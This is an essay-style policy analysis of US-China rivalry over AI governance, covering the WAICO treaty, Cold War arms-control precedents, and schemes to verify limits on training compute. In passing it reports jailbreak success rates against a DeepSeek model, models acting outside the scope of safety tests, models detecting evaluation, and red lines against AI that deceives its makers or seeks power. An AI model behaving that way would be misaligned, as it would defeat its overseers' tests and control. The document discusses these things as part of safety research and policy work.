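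Use of Chinese AI models reached 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June 2026 on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where developers can switch between models from many companies. India's World reports that this was 78 percent more than the total for American models, which implies an American total of about 14 trillion. Most ChatGPT users don't use OpenRouter, so the figure overstates China's share of all AI use. But it does suggest that many developers choose Chinese models when switching is easy.

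Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, doubts that Chinese companies can profit from this success. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she argues that nobody can charge much for an AI model that others may run freely. Fierce competition inside China pushes prices down further. The companies expected to advance China's ambitions may therefore run short of money, unless the state decides that influence abroad is worth funding.

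### "Monopoly" and "an operating system for authoritarianism"

Each government tells other countries that its rival's technology has hidden drawbacks. Sullivan calls the Chinese package "an operating system for authoritarianism". He notes that American rules for trade and finance succeeded after the Second World War because other countries chose to adopt them, so he wants Washington to offer financing and technical help wherever China already sells a cheap, ready-made package.

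Chinese officials and commentators describe American policy as exclusionary. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" when he proposed the new organisation in 2025. A year later Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and criticised governments that put their own security above that of others. *Alternative reality*, a China Daily column by Powell (2025), called the American approach "exclusivity in practice" because one country would control the whole stack and decide who could use it.

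Cai uses the term "market exclusion" more narrowly, to mean using purchasing rules, blacklists, legal liability and official warnings to keep Chinese AI models out of the American market without banning them. Cai said in August 2026 that Washington could do this, and the order that American civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI fits the prediction.

The charge of exclusion is fair in China's case, since the export controls exist to exclude it, but less fair for countries such as Brazil, which can buy American chips with a licence. China's own openness has limits. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls it openness to the spread of Chinese capabilities, because foreign companies in China still face censorship and limits on moving data. China's draft export controls would also restrict how its companies install some AI models abroad.

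Sullivan's charge is strongest for surveillance systems, which autocrats and weak democracies buy from China in times of unrest. It is weaker for open-weight AI models, because a buyer with enough skill can retrain one and run it without any Chinese company's help. But many governments lack that skill and would use the model without changing it.

### The plans side by side

China has set out its position in three documents. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Li presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan was released. The treaty to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed in July 2026. The United States has no single equivalent, so the last column is based on its 2025 plan and later statements by Trump and his officials.

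| | Initiative (2023) | Action plan (2025) | WAICO treaty (2026) | American position since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each state governs AI at home, and all have an equal say in world rules | Governments coordinate, chiefly through the UN | A council of member states | National governments, with no world body in control |
| Role of the UN | Talks on a new AI institution within the UN framework | Support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue | A separate body that works towards convergence with the UN | Limited, with efforts to counter Chinese influence |
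| Access to technology | Opposition to monopolies and exclusive groups | Open-source cooperation and help with infrastructure | Matching countries that need AI with suppliers | Packages for allies and partners, export controls for rivals |
| Safety | Testing graded by risk, and AI always under human control | Risk testing and shared warnings | Joint work on risks, in civilian AI only | Testing by national bodies such as CAISI |
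| Standards | Broad international consensus | Work through existing standards bodies | Alignment among members | Allies adopt American standards |

The plans differ most on access to technology. China wants a principle against withholding it, which would make American chip controls illegitimate, while the United States treats the right to withhold it as part of national security. The plans differ much less on who should have authority over AI. China insists on each state's sovereignty and the United States insists on national rules, so neither plan would let an outside body order a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to stop training an AI model.

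The American position depends a good deal on who is president. Biden's administration worked on common tests with its partners, and in November 2024 it brought together safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union, but not China. In its plan, Trump's administration objects to "burdensome" rules from international bodies and to Chinese influence in them. But influence in these bodies goes to those who take part. Sullivan calls technical standards "the grammar of global technology" and complains that the Trump administration seems to be stepping away from the organisations that write them.

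Money is at stake as well as influence. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect the spread of Chinese standards to help Chinese exporters and raise costs for American companies. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, thinks Beijing has moved beyond selling infrastructure and shaping technical standards, and now hopes to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance.

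### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more had joined by early August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The members include Russia, Iran and Cuba, as well as democracies such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, but no close Western ally of the United States.

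The organisation was still preparing for full operations when China ratified its treaty in early November, the first of what were by then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it, and by early December no second country appears to have done so.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, worries about that low threshold. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend (Magliveras, 2026). With three members, two could hold a meeting, and one could carry a decision if the other abstained. If all 38 ratify, 26 would be enough for a meeting, and 18 of them could carry a decision. China would have one vote like every other member,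 but as host and main supplier of technology it would have other ways to persuade them.

The organisation's members pay according to their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The council may also accept money from companies and individuals, as long as the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims. If the council agreed, a Chinese cloud company could therefore help fund the body that introduces buyers to suppliers.

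Introducing buyers to suppliers may prove more important than any rules. SESEC describes three priorities for WAICO: training and research for developing countries, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. Safety testing is not among them, although one of the treaty's stated purposes is to address AI risks jointly. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, thinks WAICO mostly brings into one organization what China was already doing country by country. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through installed technology than through documents.

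Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 thinks China could gain influence gradually through WAICO without replacing older forums. If WAICO trains officials and coordinates research, its members may come to regard Chinese approaches as normal and promote them in those forums. This is plausible but will take years to test, and Caster calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far.

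WAICO also has a much weaker oversight role than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, imagined a WAICO that could harmonise safety standards and monitor countries' compliance. But the functions listed in the treaty include coordinating rules and sharing good practice, not carrying out inspections. Military AI is outside its remit.

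### Texts that both countries signed, and texts they did not

Before Trump returned to office, the two governments could still put their names to the same documents.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Led | Supported |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity, July 2024 | Supported | Led |
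| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| WAICO treaty, July 2026 | Not a member | Led |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It was the first time the United States and China had jointly endorsed such a warning.

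In 2024, the United States and China each backed the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The American text concentrated on safe AI that would help poorer countries develop. The Chinese text was about helping those countries build their own AI in a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that could be read as a complaint about export controls. Each government could support the other's text because General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding and neither text covered military uses. The WAICO treaty has similar wording about a "non-discriminatory environment", but it lacks American support.

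In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that 60 others accepted, including China, France and India. China Daily columnist Powell took the refusal as proof that the United States wants primacy, but Britain's refusal makes that explanation less convincing. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and weak on national security, so a country could reject it because it wanted more on safety, as well as because it wanted fewer rules.

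The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a different mix of supporters. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Some leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it even though their own government did not. Google and Meta did not sign either.

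The UN has tried to give everyone one place to discuss AI governance. In August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for two bodies: a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an intergovernmental forum, which first met in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules, and Magliveras points out that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

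China supports both bodies, but Trump has ruled out any global mechanism to control AI. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight ("UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year", Al Jazeera, November 2026). He would probably need Washington's support to get it. The UN has not yet tested China's support by asking it to accept oversight of its laboratories.

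### Do rival forums weaken safety rules or improve them?

A government that dislikes one forum's rules can turn to another, which India's World calls "forum shopping". This is more tempting when the organisers also want to sell something, since a supplier that attaches strict safety conditions may lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) adds that incompatible rules create uncertainty and erode trust. For example, if American and Chinese testers measured the danger of cyberattacks in different ways, each side would struggle to interpret the other's results.

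Competition could also raise standards. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese AI models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. Chinese developers have users worldwide, so if WAICO encouraged them to test more rigorously, people outside its membership would be safer too. Parallel forums can also try different methods, and governments could then copy the best.

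The optimistic case depends on somebody asking for safety, but so far WAICO's members have mostly asked for technology. The organisation is not yet working. Once it is, it would be a good sign if Chinese AI models had to pass a WAICO safety test before members bought them, and a bad sign if a member used WAICO's approval as a reason to skip tests agreed elsewhere.

None of these forums has a binding safety rule, so there is little for the rivalry to weaken yet. The damage so far is mainly that the American and Chinese governments are both outside the Paris Call, since shared alerts are most useful when they cover the countries where companies build frontier AI. Some of this gap would exist without the rivalry, because Trump's officials object to global AI rules in general, not only to Chinese ones.

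### What other countries want

Many governments outside the two camps want a say in the rules and affordable AI that no foreign government can switch off. Safety is often a lower priority. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a panel in Shanghai that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first have to be able to use the technology. He was speaking at a Chinese event to a sympathetic audience. Ordinary people may be more cautious than their leaders, since *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found support for international rules in Brazil, India and South Africa.

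India shows how hard it is to stay independent. It is the only founding member of BRICS that did not join WAICO, partly because it distrusts Chinese influence in critical technologies. But Indian companies still use Chinese open-weight models because they can cut the price of running a service by a factor of ten. Some start-ups build their first version on an American model and then switch to a Chinese one to save money. The Indian government wants home-grown AI, but it spent less than a fifth of the 20 billion rupees it had set aside for AI in the year to March 2026. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation warns that American or Chinese suppliers could shut off access overnight.

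Other countries deal with both sides. Kenya, for example, joined the American-led network of safety institutes in 2024 and China's organisation in 2026. Dealing with both gives these countries some bargaining power while Washington and Beijing compete for them, and they could use it to ask both for the same safety tests. They have more often used it to ask for chips, training and cheap credit, which they lack.

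Britain hopes to get both camps to accept one text. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain plans to pursue it in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India, as well as WAICO members such as Brazil and Indonesia. Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, since Xi and Trump's Treasury secretary have both spoken in favour of it. Independent checks will be much harder. The G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could insist on removing them.

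## Which kinds of safety cooperation can rivals afford?

Independent checks were the hardest part of Britain's plan, and also of arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two countries competed over whose system was the better model far more openly than the United States and China do. In 1959, Vice-President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev argued in the display kitchen of an American exhibition in Moscow about whose system gave people a better life. Four years later, their governments signed two agreements to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons.

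### What the Cold War rivals could agree on

The hotline between Washington and Moscow came first, in June 1963. Both governments had suggested better communication between leaders a year earlier, but the Soviet Union would not separate the idea from its plan for complete disarmament. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how badly the two leaders needed a direct link, and the United States then proposed one that did not depend on any wider deal. Each government promised to keep the line working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. An annex settled the routes, equipment and costs. Kennedy (1963) called the link "a limited but practical step forward". The link revealed no secrets. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent a misunderstanding about the movements of its fleet.

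American officials had argued that nobody needed to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line. By the same reasoning, the United States and China could open their AI incident channel before they finish defining an incident. They would still need practical arrangements like those in the 1963 annex.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, took much longer. Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that in the early 1950s both governments made arms control proposals mainly for propaganda. President Eisenhower later wanted international inspections, but the Kremlin suspected that the inspectors would be spies. American generals and weapons scientists feared that the Soviet Union would cheat, and some argued that it could test bombs behind the moon.

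After two months of study in 1958, an international group of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Their conclusion helped start negotiations and a pause in testing that lasted nearly three years. But the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three, the Americans wanted more, and he withdrew the offer in July 1963.

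The negotiators solved the problem by leaving out underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections. Countries can detect tests in the air, under water or in space from outside. The negotiators then finished in ten days. Public alarm about radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to sign. Kennedy also won his generals' support by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but both countries went on developing weapons below ground, and much of the public pressure for a full ban faded once the most visible harm had gone.

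The two governments used the same approach in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of missile launchers. They chose launchers partly because satellites could count them. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 American silos for land-based missiles and 1,618 Soviet ones. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that both promised not to interfere with these means or use deliberate concealment.

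The freeze had no mechanism for dealing with violations, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. American satellites did detect a serious breach of the accompanying treaty on missile defence in 1983, when they found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the freeze did not limit that number. Both countries went on to fit more warheads to their missiles.

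The campaign against smallpox was easier in almost every way. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it at the World Health Organization in 1958. D. A. Henderson, an American, led the intensified effort from 1967, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The vaccine technology was old and public, so sharing it revealed no secrets, and neither country gained if the virus survived somewhere else. Health workers could check progress by searching villages for cases. The last natural infection occurred in 1977, and both countries could take some of the credit for eradicating the disease.

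Yet the Soviet Union was also preparing to use disease as a weapon. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons but has no inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that the programme had turned smallpox into a weapon, even though the Soviet government had supplied vaccine against it.

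For AI, the worry raised by this breach outweighs the reassurance from the missile agreements. From outside, a vaccine laboratory can look like a weapons laboratory, and a data centre training a dangerous AI model looks like one training a harmless model.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Sullivan thinks the comparison has some merit, because the superpowers managed to control a dangerous technology even at the height of the Cold War. But he lists five differences between nuclear arms and AI:

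1. Verification is harder. Missiles and warheads have signatures that others can detect, but nobody can count algorithms in the same way, or discover everything a given one can do.
2. The same AI model can advance science and help someone to kill. In his view, the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly straightforward.
3. Arms control dealt mainly with states that threatened each other. With AI, the danger also comes from terrorists and from systems that pursue aims of their own.
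4. Private companies drive AI development in the United States, and they compete with one another.
5. Nobody knows how fast or how far AI will advance. Nuclear weapons changed in size and speed, but governments basically knew what they were dealing with.

The first two weaken the comparison most, and each makes the other worse. An inspector who finds 50,000 chips still has to learn what they are being used for, and that use can change overnight. Sullivan slightly overstates the contrast with nuclear technology, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But a country that wants a bomb must still enrich uranium or separate plutonium in special plants that inspectors can watch, while AI has no comparable step.

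He is right that nobody can count algorithms, but the negotiators of 1972 counted missile silos rather than warheads, and chips and data centres are the closest thing AI has to silos. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and sales figures to estimate the compute at Huawei's Horinger site, but the top of their range was about four times the bottom. Estimates that rough can reveal a giant data centre but are far too imprecise to enforce a limit.

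Uncertainty about the future is a serious obstacle to limits, because a ceiling that makes sense this year may be useless in two years, but it is much less of an obstacle to talks. A government can order its companies to report accidents or submit to tests, so the role of private companies matters less than it seems. The threat from terrorists makes cooperation easier. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed their missiles at each other, whereas a group that used AI to design a virus would endanger both the United States and China.

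### What each option reveals to a rival

The options for safety cooperation between the United States and China differ in how much each side would have to disclose and how well the other could verify those disclosures.

| Option | What a rival could learn | How far it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That something went wrong, and perhaps how | It might expose a false warning, but could hardly ever detect silence |
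| Shared evaluation methods | How testers look for dangers, and possibly how to get more out of an AI model | It can try the method itself, but can't see whether the other side uses it |
| Joint research | The results, and something of the researchers' skills | It can repeat the experiments |
| Common red lines | Little beyond the promise | Hardly at all without access to laboratories |
| Verified limits on training | The size and location of data centres, and perhaps their security and workloads | Fairly well in theory, but nobody has built a full system |

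As Castro (2025) argues in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, none of the first three requires the two countries to have the same laws. They can still be risky. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify four dangers of joint technical work in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* It could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than oneself. It could also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid, or let the rival plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that it can use later.

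They then assessed four kinds of work against these dangers. They judged research on verification and the writing of shared protocols (agreed procedures and standards) to be less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A protocol mostly records what everyone already knows, so there is little to leak. Shared computers are riskier because people can use them to build more capable AI as well as to study safety.

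The low ranking of evaluations is awkward because they are the most popular proposal for talks between the two governments. To find out the worst that an AI model can do, testers have to get it to perform at its best, and developers want to know how to do that too. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some of their systems. A good test of whether AI can help make a weapon would also give anyone trying to build such an AI a way to measure their progress. Testing for false or biased statements is much less risky, but it also does less to address the gravest dangers.

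The ranking covers only the risks of cooperation, since Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits. A protocol that only describes what every laboratory already does would be very safe to agree on but would change nothing. A common definition of an AI incident, one of their examples, looks more useful because the two governments have promised to warn each other about incidents without agreeing on what counts as one.

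Such warnings would now go in both directions. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published in September 2026, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside American AI models as having acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Moonshot, a Chinese company, therefore has experience with this kind of failure that American developers could use, and vice versa.

Joint research has the best record so far. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other country, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American work has no foreign co-author. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, shows how much the two research communities agree on. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from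 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Andrew Yao, China's Turing Award winner, sat on its steering committee.

The contributors agreed on specific research priorities. They want developers of open-weight AI models to deliberately retrain a model for harm before publishing it, to see how dangerous it could become. They also want better ways to remove dangerous knowledge from these models so that nobody can easily put it back. Other priorities include tests that still work when an AI model detects that it is being tested, and shared reports of serious cyber incidents. The 2026 edition puts more emphasis than the first, from 2025, on helping societies withstand attacks, because prevention has often failed.

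Bengio and colleagues write that safety research is often "an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. But they also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Developers had too little incentive to use those methods, and more joint research won't give them a stronger one.

Shared red lines are easy to accept because they reveal almost nothing to a rival, but a promise never to build a certain kind of AI is about as hard to check as a promise never to build biological weapons. Red lines would be more useful if the governments also agreed on a test for whether an AI model has crossed them.

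### How could inspectors check a limit on training?

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would train an AI model with more than a certain amount of compute. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, outlined a way to check such a rule. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know who owns them and where they are.
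2. From time to time, software on each chip records a fingerprint of the parameters in its memory. This is a short code that changes completely if any parameter changes, but does not reveal the parameters themselves.
3. Developers keep a record of every large training run, with the data, the program and saved copies of the AI model along the way.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their fingerprints. The developer has to show which declared training run each one came from.
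5. On a computer that both sides trust, inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the run. If the results match the saved copies, the record is probably honest, and they can add up the compute it used.

Random checks are powerful because inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a secret run uses a share *f* of all registered chips and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one chip from the secret run is:

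1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that China has the equivalent of roughly two million H100 chips. If a country with two million registered chips used 20,000 of them for a secret run, that would be 1 percent of the total. Inspectors who examined 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run.

The weak point is that random checks on registered chips cannot detect a run on unregistered ones. On Epoch's middle estimate, smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for 33 such runs. The Chinese government would have to find those chips before it could comply, and it could use them if it wanted to cheat. Satellite images could help find large hidden sites, but a developer might spread the work over many small ones.

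The method also needs chips that their owners cannot secretly alter, a kind of technology that Bucknall and colleagues call nascent. And because it counts compute rather than measuring danger directly, a tight limit becomes loose if researchers find a way to train an equally capable AI model with a tenth of the compute, much as extra warheads undermined the limit on launchers.

Inspections would also show a rival more than the agreement requires, including a data centre's security systems. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, suggests a partial solution. The aircraft may carry only approved sensors that take pictures at an agreed level of detail, and the country being observed can inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. Data centre inspectors could similarly use equipment that both governments have examined and that reports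 only whether a run was within the limit.

Rivals can work on verification equipment long before they agree to any limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. This helped bring into force a treaty the two governments had signed 14 years earlier. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools for AI in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw, so that neither side could easily hide a backdoor in them.

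### What have unofficial talks produced?

Much of this discussion takes place in unofficial, or Track 2, dialogues. R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it depends on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Experts can try out ideas there, and governments have "total deniability" if nothing comes of them.

The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, which sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two teams had found early on that they could not understand each other precisely without one. At the 14th round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants worked on the terminology of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). Experts who have met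 for years still need to clarify that term, so it isn't surprising that Xi's phrase "always under human control" has led to so little.

The best evidence that the dialogue influenced policy is the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, who led the American team, says its members had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and that the two presidents then endorsed this principle. Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, so he knew the people to persuade. But the official negotiations were still slow, and the idea was not new. The dialogue probably helped each government believe the other would accept, a useful but modest contribution. At the same event, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said tension between the two countries had limited what the group achieved.

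The two governments have not announced any action on some other proposals. In April 2024, a month before the official talks in Geneva, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US China AI dialogue* urged them to set early guidelines on the use of AI-generated media in politics. Their joint announcements have included no such guidelines. In 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* recommended putting AI on the agenda of a leaders' summit and starting an official dialogue on its military uses. The presidents have since discussed AI at three summits, but their governments have not announced a dialogue on military AI.

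The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, are more ambitious. Since October 2023 they have met in Britain, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Beijing meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which rules out AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

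The scientists turned to enforcement in Venice six months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for emergency preparations, independent research on verification and a "safety assurance framework". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that this framework would require frontier developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Countries could make market access depend on compliance.

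Neither government has adopted these red lines. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, offers a convincing explanation. In Washington, the people who attend safety dialogues mostly work apart from those who brief Congress on China. Nobody has the job of passing the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions to NIST, the American standards agency. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes Americans wonder whether their views are independent.

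The essay also argues that research ties survived the political freeze of 2025 because private foundations paid for them and no president had to approve them. But this independence is also part of why officials can ignore the results. Some groups therefore address governments directly. In October 2025, former officials, scholars and business people taking part in a dialogue sent both governments joint recommendations on AI, chips and telecoms, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). Sullivan values such efforts but thinks nothing can replace direct talks between governments.

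### Four proposals for what to do next

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its security. Talks would help both do this well. The two countries could exchange warnings of new threats and ways to test whether an AI model can design a pathogen or escape human control. Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from China's system of registering and testing AI models, though they should not copy its censorship.

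Parallel safety does not require either country to trust the other's promises. Sheehan wants officials to gain confidence that the other side understands the dangers. A delegation can easily say that it takes a danger seriously, but it will struggle to answer detailed questions about tests it has never run. Good answers do not prove that the country will act, but they show more about what it understands than a speech would. Without such contact, each government will tend to assume that the other is racing ahead without precautions.

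*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) proposes an agenda based on this approach. Experts from both governments would meet regularly to discuss cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not negotiate, and they would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American AI models or pressure on China to stop publishing open-weight models. The agenda does include how to make open-weight models safer, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

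They also want each side to send both officials with authority and people who understand the technology. They write that the mismatch between the two delegations in Geneva in 2024 let the talks drift into politics and trade. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China centre, calls that meeting "shambolic". The two governments do not seem to have taken this advice yet, with trade and economic officials leading the New York round in September 2026.

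Knight and Singer (2026) go further in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay, and argue for common safety baselines. They compare AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but follow the same safety standards. Common baselines are needed because American government tests found that common tricks for getting around safeguards worked 94 percent of the time on a DeepSeek model and 8 percent of the time on comparable American ones.

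Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries share how they test but not what they find, so that neither gives away secrets. One example is an experiment in which people with different levels of training try to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, some with help from AI and some without. American and Chinese scientists could discuss how to run the experiment safely and how to choose the stand-in, but would not share the prompts that got the most help from the AI.

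Knight and Singer's main precedent is gene editing. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China punished him and brought its rules closer to international standards, at least on paper. The case shows that China will accept outside standards in a sensitive science. But China acted after an embarrassing scandal, and the new rules gave no rival an advantage, so the case fits Sheehan's parallel approach at least as well as it fits joint standards.

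The most demanding proposals would limit frontier AI itself. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The heads of American companies have also called for slower development. *America First Meets Safety First*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that a deal would serve American interests because Washington cannot keep compute from China forever, and each tenfold increase in compute brings much less than a tenfold improvement in AI. If China will have very powerful AI anyway, the article reasons, the United States is better off agreeing on terms.

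These proposals suit different problems. Parallel safety works for precautions that help a country even if its rival does nothing, such as guarding an AI model's parameters against theft. It can do little about precautions that would make a country fall behind, such as the waiting period in Amodei's plan. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

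If it does, the two governments will need verification, which takes years to develop. Yet Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander, and Knight and Singer say little or nothing about joint verification research. This is a serious gap, since Bucknall and colleagues rank such research among the safest things for rivals to work on together. The experts of 1958 did their work five years before the nuclear test ban, and it gave negotiators a much better idea of what was possible.

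### Cheating, leaks and delay

Sceptics can point to Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, as proof that a determined government will sign an agreement and break it. This is currently a decisive objection to limits on training, because nobody could reliably detect a secret run on hidden chips. It is much weaker against smaller steps. For example, the United States could explain to China how it tests AI models for biological dangers. It would lose very little if China never used the method, and everyone would be a bit safer if China did.

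The fear of leaks is harder to answer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety technology often has other uses. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models safer but also more capable. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. That principle is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can reliably measure those percentages in advance.

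One option is to cooperate on methods that should add little to an AI model's abilities. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* suggests several, such as ways to detect when a system starts behaving hazardously. The United States made a similar choice when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, since the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. RAND adds that earlier contact between the two countries helped, whereas a lack of it later hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. On that evidence, it would be a mistake to wait for an emergency before starting technical talks.

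The third worry is that China will use talks to gain time or influence. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a Chinese diplomatic "offensive" on AI governance, which included two Chinese experts speaking by video at a Capitol Hill event in the spring of 2026. This worry has some precedent in the Cold War. In September 1961, the Soviet Union suddenly resumed nuclear testing after nearly three years without tests, and it had plainly been preparing during the negotiations.

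But that pause held back American testing too. The exchanges that Sheehan and the Brookings paper propose would not slow any American laboratory, so China could not use them to catch up. It could still use them to argue for looser chip controls, which is why Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials offered to cooperate on safety only in exchange for chips.

Small tasks with deadlines would help each side judge whether the other is serious. For example, before their next meeting, the two governments could name the offices that will answer the AI incident channel and exchange a test message, much as American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour.
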